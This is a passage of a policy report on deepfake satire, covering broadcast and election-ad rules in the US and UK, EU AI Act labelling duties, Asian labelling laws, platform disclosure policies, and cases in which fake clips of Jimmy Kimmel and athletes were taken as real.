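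Invisible watermarks don't solve the problem either. Ofcom's technical staff tested common schemes and found that people could remove some of the marks from images. A broadcaster can at least keep a complete, labelled copy of the sketch online, so a journalist who receives a suspicious extract can find the original. This matters more now that people unconnected to late-night shows are making their own fake clips of the hosts. *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (Veltman, 2026) discusses these clips.

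### Candidates' advertisements in America and Britain

An American station has little control over a synthetic likeness in a candidate's own advertisement. Section 315 of the federal Communications Act gives stations "no power of censorship" over such material. If a candidate buys airtime and appears in the advertisement, the station must run it as delivered, even if it contains a deepfake of her opponent. In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the US Supreme Court held that people whom a candidate defames on air cannot sue the station for libel, because the station had no right to cut the words.

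The no-censorship rule covers candidates but not independent groups, so a station can refuse a deepfake from a political action committee and may be liable if it accepts one that defames someone. Its lawyers therefore have to check who bought the advertisement before they review its content.

The broadcaster exemptions in state deepfake laws do little to protect comedy. Exemptions for genuine news reporting often still require a disclaimer if the station suspects that the material is fake, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Exemptions for stations that merely carry an advertisement don't cover a programme's own deepfakes. A comedy producer therefore has to rely on the state's parody exemption, if there is one.

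The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, proposed a national disclosure rule in *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024). According to the law firm Pillsbury, a station would have to tell each political advertiser about the rule and ask whether the advertisement contained AI-generated content. If it did, the station would broadcast a standard notice.

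The FCC's proposal avoided violating the ban on censorship by having the station add a notice and leave the candidate's advertisement intact. But the notice would apply to any AI-generated content, so a fake speech by an opponent could get the same warning as an AI-generated crowd. The proposal also depended on advertisers answering honestly about their use of AI. The FCC asked what a station should do if the advertiser didn't reply or if a third party reported that an advertisement used AI, according to *FCC Releases NPRM on AI Disclosure Requirements for Political Ads*.

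Both Republican-appointed commissioners opposed the plan. One of them, Brendan Carr, called it "a recipe for chaos", according to TV Tech's *FCC Takes First Step in Effort to Require Disclosure of AI-Generated Content*. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he argued that the proposal echoed a Democratic Party initiative and would change the rules just before an election. The chairman of the Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance, said the FCC had no authority to impose such disclaimers. Broadcasters also preferred legislation, according to *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2024).

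The FCC has not adopted the proposal, and adoption became unlikely when Carr became its chairman in January 2025. According to the Wiley Rein alert, federal law still did not regulate AI in political advertisements in June 2026. The same deepfake political advertisement may therefore carry a warning in one state but not in another.

British stations have much more control than American ones. The law bans political advertising on television and radio, and parties receive free slots instead. Ofcom's rules set minimum requirements for the length, frequency, allocation and scheduling of these party broadcasts. Each party makes its own film, but the station is responsible to Ofcom for ensuring that the film follows the Code's rules on offence, fairness and privacy. Stations also give the parties guidelines on acceptable content. A British station could send back a party's deepfake of a rival leader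 confessing to a crime, while an American station might have to broadcast the equivalent.

### Whether synthetic likenesses have become normal

No one seems to have counted how many television programmes contain synthetic likenesses, though people who worry about "normalization" usually assume they are already common. Testing that assumption would require a yearly count, using a consistent definition, and a comparison with total output. Ofcom's account of its 2026 research lists what holds producers back, including uncertainty about copyright, lack of skills and fear for their reputations, but gives no estimate of how many programmes use AI likenesses.

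The only evidence of how common synthetic likenesses are on air is individual examples, several of which broadcasters promoted as novelties. Channel 4 said in 2025 that *Dispatches* was the first British television programme to use an AI presenter, and Byam Shaw described ITV's series as the first of its kind. The practice probably isn't routine if each new case makes the news. Louisa Compton, Channel 4's head of news and current affairs, said the channel would not make a habit of using AI presenters.

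But counting headlines could also underestimate how often broadcasters use synthetic likenesses. They don't issue a press release when an editor uses a cloned voice to fix one mispronounced word, and viewers may never learn of it. Cost is also likely to encourage wider use. Nick Parnes, whose company made the *Dispatches* film, said AI presenters were becoming cheaper relative to humans every week. In 2023 the scholar writing in The Conversation predicted that ITV's series would be the "tip of the iceberg". Nearly four years later, the public evidence neither confirms nor rules out that prediction.

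Ofcom found that 22% of internet users reported encountering fake or deceptive images or videos online. This figure does not measure how many synthetic likenesses appear on television, or how many of the online fakes were harmless jokes.

"Normal" can also mean acceptable, and surveys are better evidence of that. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey of 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 conducted for the BBC in April and May 2025, found that 58% were nervous about the use of generative AI in media and entertainment. The worry persisted even though 58% had also used such tools themselves.

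Ipsos also held online workshops where 36 people discussed specific uses. They had become more comfortable with AI special effects since a similar exercise in 2023, but they objected to copying a well-known presenter's voice and had become more opposed to AI commentary on live sport. But they were discussing scenarios, and a group that small can't show how common its views are. NBC's recaps also differed from live commentary, because Michaels had agreed and editors could check the recordings before subscribers heard them.

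News audiences in other countries are also cautious about AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* drew on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, the United States and Japan, in June and July 2025. Respondents preferred journalism led by humans, with AI helping behind the scenes on tasks such as editing and translation.

Neither survey's headline findings isolate the case that matters most to an entertainment producer, which is a clearly labelled double of someone who agreed to appear. Someone can distrust AI in the news and still enjoy a comedy featuring a synthetic Idris Elba. A broadcaster could test viewers' reactions by showing them the same sketch with different information about consent and asking whether the double was acceptable. This would cost little compared with making a series.

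## Labelling a satirical fake under national law and platform rules

A broadcaster's caption or closing reveal helps only while it stays with the programme. When a satirical clip circulates online, viewers depend on whatever labels are still attached. Both governments and platforms have rules about these labels.

### What each kind of label survives

A visible notice is a word or icon that viewers can see, or a spoken equivalent. Metadata is information stored in the file, such as which AI tool made it and when. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture or sound that people can't perceive but a detector can find. According to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Google supports C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin in metadata, and uses its own invisible watermark, SynthID.

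| Label | Cropping | Re-encoding | Screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice in the picture | Survives if it is in the part someone keeps | Survives unless it becomes too blurred to read | Survives |
| Notice beside the video | Lost if only the video remains | Lost, because it is not in the file | Survives only if the recording includes it |
| Metadata | Survives if the editing program keeps it | Survives if the software copies it | Lost, because the recording is a new file |
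| Invisible watermark | Usually survives a moderate crop | Usually survives moderate compression | May survive with a weaker signal |

Metadata can hold the most detail but is the easiest to lose. A digital signature can reveal tampering, but it can't restore deleted metadata.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no single hidden mark is currently good enough for most material. AI companies that sign it must normally put both digitally signed metadata and a watermark in audio, images and video. Together, these marks should withstand compression, cropping, mirroring, screen recording and filming of the screen with a camera, as far as technically feasible.

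These are targets, not test results. The Code of Practice sets no passing score, and companies may rely on their own tests until common benchmarks exist. They must also offer a detection tool, usually free, but a viewer may not know which company's tool to try. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together. Even then, a clip with no mark could be fake, because it may have been made with a tool that doesn't add one.

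### Who must label a deepfake in the EU

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, "providers", which supply AI systems, must put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. "Deployers", which use the systems, must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. Deployers can't rely on the providers' marks to do this, because viewers would need special software to read them.

The Act uses "deepfake" more broadly than most people do, covering fake objects, places and events as well as people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't bind the courts, extend the term to things that don't exist but plausibly could. Channel 4's invented *Dispatches* presenter would therefore probably have counted as a deepfake if an EU broadcaster had shown her under these rules. The Commission gives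 a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower as an example of something that wouldn't count.

The test of realism is also stricter than the American reasonable-viewer test. A deployer must consider everyone likely to see the clip, including children, elderly people and others who may be easier to fool. If the clip would look authentic to them, it can be a deepfake even if most adults would recognise it as fake. The maker's intentions don't matter. More satire will meet this definition than Minnesota's, but meeting it creates a duty to add a label rather than a possible jail sentence.

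People who use AI for "purely personal, non-professional" activity are not deployers. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity is acting professionally, so a comedian with advertising income has to label deepfakes, while a hobbyist may not have to. Employees are not deployers separate from their company. Platforms and broadcasters that only carry other people's deepfakes are not deployers, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the labels.

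The duty can also apply to people outside the EU if they foresee that people there will see the clip. The Commission gives posting on the open internet as an example. Kohls told an American court that Minnesota's law would cost him income. If he regularly earns money from his videos, a new one like the Harris clip might need a label under EU law, though a European regulator would probably not make pursuing him a priority.

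Garina (2026) reported in June, in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, that the Commission's draft guidelines might require an individual to label a public deepfake about a matter of public interest. The final version, published in July, lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media as outside the Act. On that reading, someone who earns nothing from a deepfake could deceive many voters with it without breaking Article 50.

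A court might not accept that reading. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a similar exemption in data protection law, for "purely personal" activity, did not cover publishing information about people on a website open to everyone. If the court took the same approach to the AI Act, the prankster would have to label the fake.

### The lighter duty for satire

The AI Act requires a deployer to disclose a deepfake even when it is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". This is a mild form of labelled safe harbour, since it changes only where the label goes.

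The Commission defines satirical works as those that use humour to criticise society, politics, business or public figures. The definition includes mockery and pastiche, so a satirist doesn't have to show that the joke is about the person whose face appears in it. The American distinction between parody and satire might require the satirist to show this.

The harder condition to meet is "evidently", which requires that the audience be able to recognise the satire, perhaps from its exaggerated style or because it appears in a place known for comedy. If it is unclear whether the clip is satire, the ordinary labelling rules apply. They also apply when a work is both informative and creative, because the Commission gives priority to the informative side. A satirical news programme that uses a deepfake to explain a real scandal could therefore lose the lighter treatment.

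The EU's lighter duty applies only to clips that look real enough to be deepfakes but are obviously satirical. Deadpan satire, which labels damage most, will often not be obvious enough to qualify. It must then carry the kind of prominent label that the Babylon Bee told American courts would ruin its humour.

### Where the notice goes

Under the Code of Practice, an ordinary visual deepfake must carry an icon or equivalent label built around the letters "AI". The label should normally be in the picture, for example in the top right corner, where viewers will notice it without clicking. In a video, it must appear at the beginning, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio must start with a short spoken warning, with reminders where appropriate in longer recordings. The Code doesn't set a minimum size for the icon.

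Repeating the icon at intervals only partly protects against label loss. If it appears for the first three seconds of every half-minute, a random ten-second extract from the middle of a long video has a 43% chance (13 in 30) of including any part of the icon and a 23% chance of including all three seconds. Someone who wants to hide the icon can take a clip from between its appearances. Keeping it on screen throughout, as ITV did with its "Deep Fake" caption, would prevent this, and the Code encourages but does not require it.

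For evidently satirical work, the icon can go next to the video, in an accompanying description or in the credits. A gallery can print it on a leaflet or ticket. The icon must still be noticeable without any extra action by the viewer. Garina points out that the Code gives no detailed guidance on how this flexible arrangement should work. The Code lists end credits as a possible place for the notice but requires disclosure by the time a viewer first sees the deepfake, so a producer would be unwise to rely on end credits alone.

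The lighter rule works for people who watch satire where its maker posted it, but it allows the labels that reposting removes most easily. The Harris video had "PARODY" in its title, and that label disappeared when Musk shared the clip. An icon beside the frame would probably have disappeared too.

Viewers also learn less from the icon than from a parody label. It shows that AI was involved, but a viewer who sees "AI" on a politician's speech may wonder whether the whole speech is fake or whether someone only cleaned up the sound. Bontcheva and colleagues report that, in user tests for the EU icon, versions with explicit wording such as "modified" were significantly clearer. The Code therefore offers icons that add "generated" or "modified", although neither word identifies the clip as a joke.

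### Which EU duties apply now

The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, left that date unchanged but gave providers of AI systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Providers of newer systems had to add them from August. Both duties are now fully in force.

Deepfakes made before 2 August don't need labels retroactively, but the Commission says AI-written text on public matters may need one if it is published after that date, even if it was made earlier. This difference implies that a satirist could post an unlabelled deepfake in December if it was finished in July, though proving when it was finished might be difficult.

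Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a comedy company with a turnover of €400,000 could face at most €12,000. National authorities handle most enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional, but it makes it easier to show compliance. The European Commission names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories to the part for providers. Its examples of signatories to the part for deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari and Getty Images, but no broadcaster or comedy producer. These are only examples, but they suggest that the Code has so far attracted advertisers more than satirists.

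### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require much more of platforms than Article 50 does. AI services must add visible labels to realistic synthetic content and put metadata in the file. Platforms must check for that metadata and tell viewers when they find it. If there is no metadata but the user declares the content as AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If the user declares nothing but the platform finds signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be synthetic.

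A Chinese national standard also requires the text of the visible label to be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side, and to stay on screen for at least two seconds at the start of a video. On an ordinary phone video, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high, compared with the 43 pixels that California's AB 502 requires.

The Chinese rules have no exemption for satire. A user can ask an AI service for a copy without a visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record for at least six months, and the user still has to declare the content when posting it. Someone who mocks officials may worry more about the record than the label, because the record could help the authorities identify them.

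India's rules for online platforms, as amended in February 2026, cover synthetic audio and video that portray people or events in a way viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. Services that create such material must label it prominently and, where feasible, attach lasting metadata. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer.

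An earlier Indian draft would have made the label cover at least 10% of the picture. The government dropped that requirement after objections, which removed the label-size problem that had seriously weakened California's AB 2839. But the final rules exempt only things like routine editing and good-faith educational material, and don't mention satire. India also cut the time platforms have to act on a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three, so they are unlikely to spend long considering whether a clip is satire.

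South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Companies that offer AI products or services must clearly disclose that output is AI-generated if it is hard to distinguish from reality. For artistic or creative expression, they may do this in a way that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of the work. The Act doesn't mention satire, but a satirical sketch should usually count as creative expression.

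Korea's labelling duty falls on companies that supply AI, not on people who simply use it, so a comedian who makes a clip with somebody else's tool generally has no duty under this Act. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. But the country's election ban may prevent a satirist from publishing a realistic campaign clip in the 90 days before a vote.

### What the platforms require

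Satirists also have to follow the rules of the platform where they post, regardless of local law. Platforms revise these rules often. The table shows the main provisions as they stood in early 2026.

| Platform | What users must disclose | What they need not disclose | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic altered or synthetic content, such as a real person appearing to say something they did not | Clearly unrealistic scenes, animation and minor edits | YouTube may add a label; repeat offenders risk removal of videos or loss of advertising income |
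| Meta | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that someone created or altered digitally | Cartoon-style video and minor edits | Meta may add a label or penalise the account |
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated images, audio and video | Obviously artistic styles, such as anime, and minor edits | TikTok may label, restrict or remove the post |
| X | No general duty, but users may not share deceptive media likely to cause harm | Memes and satire that don't cause significant confusion | X may label the post, limit its reach or remove it |

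None of the first three platforms exempts a realistic deepfake from disclosure just because it is satire. X gives satire more freedom, but its exception doesn't apply if the post confuses many people, which the poster can't reliably predict. X also requires parody accounts to identify themselves at the start of the account name, but this only helps people who see the original post, not a copy on another account.

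TikTok bans some deepfakes even if they carry a label. For example, users may not show a public figure falsely endorsing something or use a private person's likeness without permission. The fictional presenter's double that endorsed four rival candidates could break the first rule, although the joke depends on nobody believing the endorsements.

Meta may allow a satirical post that would otherwise break certain rules, provided that the post mocks its offensive element. Meta published this exception after its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, ruled in 2021 on a meme about Turkey's attitude to the Armenian genocide. Meta had removed the meme as hate speech. The Board ordered the company to restore it and recommended that moderators get enough time and context to assess satire.

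When someone asks YouTube to remove a synthetic copy of their face or voice, parody improves the uploader's chances but doesn't guarantee that the clip will stay up. Reviewers also consider whether the clip is realistic, whether it is labelled and whether people can identify the person. They are more likely to be concerned if a public figure appears to commit a crime or endorse a product or candidate.

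### How likeness detection works

People can't ask for the removal of a clip they don't know about. YouTube's likeness detection tool, which it began offering widely to creators in October 2025, searches for videos that may contain a synthetic copy of someone's face. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Enrolment.** The creator agrees to the use of their biometric data, then supplies government identification and a short video of their face.
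2. **Matching.** YouTube compares the face with those in newly uploaded videos and lists possible matches for the creator.
3. **Request.** The creator watches the matches and decides whether to ask for removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim or do nothing.
4. **Review.** YouTube assesses a privacy request using the factors described above, including parody.

A match shows only that two faces look alike. It doesn't show that the clip is fake, that the person objected or that the uploader was serious, and the list of matches can include genuine footage. Leaving the decision to a person is essential for satire, because an automatic block on matching faces would remove legal parody along with fraud.

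The tool initially matched faces but not voices, which limited its use against clips like Kohls's. His video combined a cloned voice with real campaign footage, so a search for Harris's face would have returned it among a great many genuine clips. A voice search might have been more useful, though it could also have returned clips of impressionists.

In March 2026 YouTube began offering the tool to some politicians, government officials and journalists. They are frequent targets of harmful deepfakes, but also the people satirists most need to be free to mock. The tool can give a politician a list of jokes about herself, most of which she would previously have missed. How well the system protects satire depends on how often YouTube rejects removal requests. Outsiders could judge this if YouTube regularly published the number of requests and refusals, with parody counted separately.

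### How often platforms add labels

The Oversight Board has pushed Meta towards labelling and away from removal. In February 2024 it ruled on a video edited to make President Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's policy at the time banned only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they hadn't said. Meta had left this video up because it used no AI and altered Biden's apparent actions rather than his speech.

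The Board agreed that the video could stay but called the policy incoherent because either technique could mislead a viewer. It recommended labels for significantly altered material. Meta announced broader labelling that spring and stopped removing videos solely because someone had manipulated them. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) states that the company has been working on identifying and labelling AI content since February 2024.

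Applying the new labels has been difficult. In November 2025 the Board considered a video of a protest in Serbia that someone had altered to look like a demonstration for the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. It again agreed that the video could stay up, but found that Meta should have given it the more prominent label for content with a high risk of deceiving people.

Audits suggest that platforms often fail to label AI-generated posts. In 2025 journalists at Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta sometimes failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

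In a smaller test in October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its metadata intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a notice they had to look for in the description. One video can't establish a failure rate, but the test shows that keeping metadata achieves little if the platform doesn't read it or show users the result.

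Both tests took place before the EU's Article 50 duties began, so they don't measure compliance with them. They also measured whether platforms detected AI content, not whether honest users had disclosed it. A new audit could post the same clips from several EU countries, with and without their metadata, and record what viewers see. It should include satire, because a platform that labels many fakes may still be bad at telling satire from deception.

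### One clip on two platforms

Suppose a comedy company in Dublin uses a commercial AI tool to make a realistic clip of Ireland's finance minister solemnly announcing that the state will pay pensions in biscuits. The company sells advertising around its videos, so it is a deployer. It made the clip in December 2026 and plans to post it on YouTube and TikTok. Assuming that the platforms still have the disclosure rules described above, the clip needs these labels:

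- **Hidden marks on both platforms.** The AI tool's provider must add a machine-readable mark, and if it follows the Code of Practice, the video will have both metadata and a watermark. The company should avoid editing software that strips the metadata.
- **An EU notice on both platforms.** If the satire is evident, the notice may go beside the video. If some of the likely audience could miss the joke, the ordinary rules apply and the notice belongs in the picture.
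- **YouTube's disclosure.** The company must declare when uploading the video that it contains realistic altered or synthetic content.
- **TikTok's disclosure.** The company must turn on the label for AI-generated content.

The platform's own label may also serve as the EU notice, because the Commission lets deployers rely on a platform's labelling tool if the label is clear to viewers. A label that appears only when someone opens the video's description would not be clear enough. The simplest solution is to keep a small "AI generated" icon in the picture throughout the video and also use both platforms' disclosure tools.

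No rule here requires the word "parody", but adding it would be sensible. It would help make the satire evident and help YouTube's reviewers if the minister asked for the clip to be removed. None of these labels gives the company permission to use his face. Data protection law and any national rights over a person's image still apply.

A stranger might then crop out the icon and repost the clip as a leaked announcement. He edited the video without using AI, so he is probably not a deployer. In that case, Article 50 would require a label from the comedians but not from him.

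### Whether labelling burdens the wrong people

Critics of broad labelling object that honest creators spend time on labels and risk putting off their audience, while people who want to deceive remove the marks or use software that never adds them. The title of Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares the EU's marking rules to a badge of shame. The comparison fits satirists fairly well, since an icon meant to prevent fraud can make a legitimate joke look suspicious.

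The law firm Slaughter and May says it could be hard to decide who is responsible under the Act if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it widely. The provider may have used a robust mark, and the original deployer may have added a proper notice.

Regulators answer that labels protect the public as well as the person in the clip. When it published the Code of Practice, the European Commission (2026) argued that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see and hear. *EU will mandate labels on authentic-looking AI content starting August 2* (Bonk, 2026) quotes another argument for the rules, that labelling is also "a matter of democracy protection". These are good reasons to want labels, but they don't explain how to get deceptive clips labelled.

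The provider's duty is a better answer because a fraudster who uses a mainstream AI tool gets a hidden mark whether he wants one or not. Many people won't know how to remove it or won't bother. The AI Act also covers open-source systems, but a skilled user who runs one on his own computer may be able to switch off the marking. Hidden marks are therefore still useful, though they should help identify careless deceivers more often than expert ones.

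Hidden marks help ordinary viewers only if platforms look for them. Article 50 doesn't require platforms to do this if they only carry other people's deepfakes. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so. Unlike Article 50, it covers fakes made without AI, so it could apply to a clip like the Biden video.

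The EU could reduce the burden on satirists and catch more deceivers by requiring the largest platforms to check every upload for hidden marks and show viewers what they find. China already requires platforms to check metadata. The EU could adopt that duty without also requiring records, as China does, of who asked for unlabelled copies. If someone cropped out a satirist's label, platforms would then be more likely to restore it.

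## How jokes come to be taken for real footage

Viewers recognise a joke from labels, but also from the name of the account, the rest of the sketch, the kind of programme it came from and whether the events shown could really happen. A realistic clip that loses these clues may have nothing left to mark it as comedy.

It is harder to show that people then believed the clip. View counts and shares are easy to collect, but people also share clips they know are fake because they find them funny or want to make an opponent look bad. Evidence of belief is stronger when someone acts on a clip, writes something only a believer would write, or tells a pollster that the claim is true. The best-known cases of 2026 drew many views, but there is little evidence that viewers believed them.

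### How the context disappears

A picture that spread around the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026 seemed to show the half-time performer, the Puerto Rican singer Bad Bunny, burning an American flag while wearing a dress. McCarthy (2026), in *AI-generated image of Bad Bunny burning flag circulates ahead of Super Bowl*, traced it to a Facebook page whose description read "100% Not Real everything is Satire". That disclaimer was on the page, not in the picture, so it was lost when people copied the picture to X. The picture had more than 960,000 views there by the next day, according to DW's *Bad Bunny Super Bowl show fuels viral fakes* (2026). It still had Google's invisible watermark, which fact-checkers found by uploading the picture to Google's chatbot, Gemini, but few people scrolling through X would do that.

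Some people wrote captions that presented the scene as real. One Facebook post read, "This is the man that the NFL chose", according to Tuquero's *Image of Bad Bunny in a dress and burning the U.S. flag* (2026). The writer either believed the picture or wanted others to, but it is unclear from the post which.

A joke is also more convincing when it comes from somebody the viewer trusts. McCarthy reported that the conservative commentator Benny Johnson was among those who shared the flag picture while urging people to boycott the show or watch a rival one. Johnson's followers saw a familiar name instead of a page that called itself satire. Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris clip had the same effect on a much larger audience.

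Sometimes real events are so odd that a fake one seems plausible. A man dressed as a bush at the Super Bowl would normally be an obvious joke, but Bad Bunny's halftime show hired performers at $18.70 an hour to dress as clumps of grass. One of them wrote that they had orders not to move because "there's no wind in Puerto Rico". Five days after the show, the music producer Diplo posted an apparently AI-generated video of himself as one of the bushes, captioned "surprise". Complex's *No, Diplo Didn’t Play a Bush at Bad Bunny’s Super Bowl Halftime*, which credits Billboard with spotting the inconsistencies, pointed out that the stadium in the video has a roof and the real one doesn't.

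Diplo's video is about as harmless as a synthetic likeness can be, since he posted it himself and insulted nobody. There is very little evidence that it fooled anyone. The radio station WVOK quotes a commenter who called it "a new level of industry plant", but someone could make that pun whether or not they believed the video.

Cutting a clip before the punchline ought to mislead people too, but it is hard to find a documented case in which the cut alone convinced people that a joke was real. The closest example is an advertisement from the Republican Senate primary in Texas, in which Ken Paxton's campaign showed his opponent John Cornyn happily dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Small text at the end described some of the video as AI "satire that does not represent real events", according to Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*.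 Anyone who saw only the dance would have missed the notice. Extracts can also outlast the original, as happened with one network's long videos, which were not jokes. Dozens of TikTok accounts recirculated moments from them, and those clips stayed up after YouTube removed the source channels, The Next Web reported.

### The fake late-night monologues of 2026

A plausible setting was almost enough by itself to make one group of fakes pass for real. While Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts a late-night talk show on ABC, was on holiday in the summer of 2026, dozens of YouTube videos seemed to show him giving monologues about that week's politics. LateNighter, an online publication about late-night television, found examples from as early as late May on at least half a dozen channels.

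Talk-show hosts are unusually easy to copy because they stand or sit in one place and talk to the camera, and plenty of clear recordings of their voices are online. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who analyses deepfakes, told Veltman that he can often animate a single picture of a host, using a script and 15 seconds of the host's voice.

The people who made the Kimmel videos took even less trouble. Their synthetic host gestured oddly and stressed the wrong words, then disappeared after about ten seconds while the cloned voice carried on over news footage. One clip repeatedly called Todd Blanche, Trump's former personal lawyer, a senator. But the thumbnails closely matched those of Kimmel's real monologues, and many viewers decide what they are watching from the thumbnail and the first few seconds.

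A political monologue from Kimmel also looks normal in a feed, because he talks about politics on television and his show posts the clips. Jed Rosenzweig, LateNighter's editor, told Veltman that a fake "just has to look like one more Jimmy Kimmel clip". Roughly a quarter of Americans watch late-night shows regularly, and more of them watch clips online than full programmes on television, so they are used to seeing a host outside the full programme. A sceptical viewer who asks whether Kimmel would say such a thing about Trump will usually conclude that he would.

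Many of the videos had very few viewers, but one about Trump dozing off at a funeral collected nearly 800,000 views in four days before it disappeared. Commenters wrote as though Kimmel had made the videos. One thanked him "for taking time out of your vacation to create this video". That comment is much better evidence of belief than a view, because the writer knew Kimmel was away and had found a way to explain the video. But fake praise would help make the videos look genuine, and LateNighter warned that nobody can tell whether the commenters were real viewers or part of the same operation.

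A smaller wave had come in September 2025, when ABC suspended Kimmel's show. At least a dozen crude fakes of Kimmel and his sidekick appeared on TikTok and drew hundreds of thousands of views, according to LateNighter's *AI Clips of Jimmy Kimmel Are Spreading on Social Media*. That month people also spread a claim that Kimmel's father was dead. When his father then appeared in the studio audience, some fans were confused, according to Sarabi (2025), *Jimmy Kimmel's rarely-seen dad makes surprise appearance*. Seeing him would only have confused people who had believed the claim, so this is fairly good evidence that some did, though it doesn't show how many.

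TikTok, Google and Meta pointed Veltman to their labelling rules and detection tools, but they enforced the rules unevenly. Meta took down a page of Kimmel fakes after NPR sent it an example. A fake Jon Stewart talking about Italy's prime minister had been on TikTok for more than two months without a visible label. On YouTube, a fake Kimmel monologue about Trump's golf had been up for three weeks and had more than 230,000 views.

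It isn't clear who removed the clip with nearly 800,000 views. YouTube may have taken it down, ABC or Kimmel's representatives may have complained, or the uploader may have deleted it once people stopped watching. Within hours, another channel in the network posted a new monologue. Deleting individual videos does little to stop people who still have their channels and can make another video the same afternoon.

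### Whether the monologues are parody

The fake monologues contain few jokes, and LateNighter compared them to partisan video essays packaged as Kimmel's show. A shortage of jokes can't settle whether something is parody, because the Supreme Court declined in *Campbell* to judge how good a joke is. The purpose of the imitation is a better guide. LateNighter describes nothing in the videos that makes fun of Kimmel, so they don't look like parodies of him. They might be satire because they attack Trump, but then the maker has to explain why attacking Trump required Kimmel's face and voice. The maker probably used them because people click on Kimmel and trust him.

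The channels suggest the same motive. Up to six were listed as collaborators on a single video, though they used at least five languages and otherwise posted things like Brazilian football highlights and Thai military dramas. According to LateNighter, this looked more like a content farm than a political campaign. The makers did not answer Veltman's questions, so their motive is still an inference.

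Two YouTube channels posted deepfakes of Jack Smith, the former special counsel, sitting at a desk and warning that Trump and his allies were in legal trouble. Indicator reported that these videos drew more than 1 million views. Nobody would call them parody. The Kimmel videos follow almost the same formula, and they seem like comedy mainly because Kimmel is a comedian.

Someone could still use the same tools to make a real parody. If a synthetic Kimmel spent his monologue begging Trump for a job, viewers could recognise it as mockery of Kimmel. Drafters face a harder problem where exemptions also protect "comment" or "commentary", because the fake monologues are plainly commentary on politics. An exemption could address this by protecting commentary in an imitated voice only if viewers can tell that the voice is an imitation.

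### Invented quotations from athletes

A similar business targeted sports fans before the Super Bowl. *NFL Fan Free Zone* (2026), by Alethea, a company that sells software for tracking online risks, describes networks of fake fan pages, many of them run from Vietnam and India. The pages posted invented quotations and AI-made pictures to send readers to websites full of advertisements.

One fake quotation had George Kittle of the San Francisco 49ers complaining about the attention paid to Charlie Kirk, the murdered conservative activist. A single copy attracted more than 5,000 likes and 744 comments in 48 hours, which shows only that people reacted. But Kittle wrote that he was responding because of "wild messages I'm receiving from people", according to Front Office Sports. People who send a player angry messages about a quotation probably think he said it, so the evidence of belief is better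 here than for the flag picture.

Jason Kelce, a retired player, also had to deny a quotation containing the phrase "bad fit for America's future". Even the reports correcting it differ on whom it insulted. Front Office Sports says Bad Bunny, while Oman Observer's *Global sports face challenges from 'AI slop' misinformation* (2026) says Bad Bunny's critics. The Oman Observer article also states that thousands of people believed the Kelce and Kittle quotations. That may well be true, but the article cites no survey, and the number looks like a guess based on likes and comments.

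The owners presented their pages as fan communities and wanted readers to take these quotations literally, so none of the quotations was a joke that went wrong. A parody exemption shouldn't protect the pages, although an owner who is sued might well claim that it does.

The most popular falsehoods about the half-time show did not involve AI. DW found that an old video of Bad Bunny sitting at a baseball game had more than a million views on X, where a user claimed he had refused to stand for the national anthem. Another post wrongly identified a child actor in the show as a boy whom immigration agents had arrested in Minneapolis. It had more than 10.3 million views, over ten times as many as the flag picture.

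### Attack advertisements in the midterms

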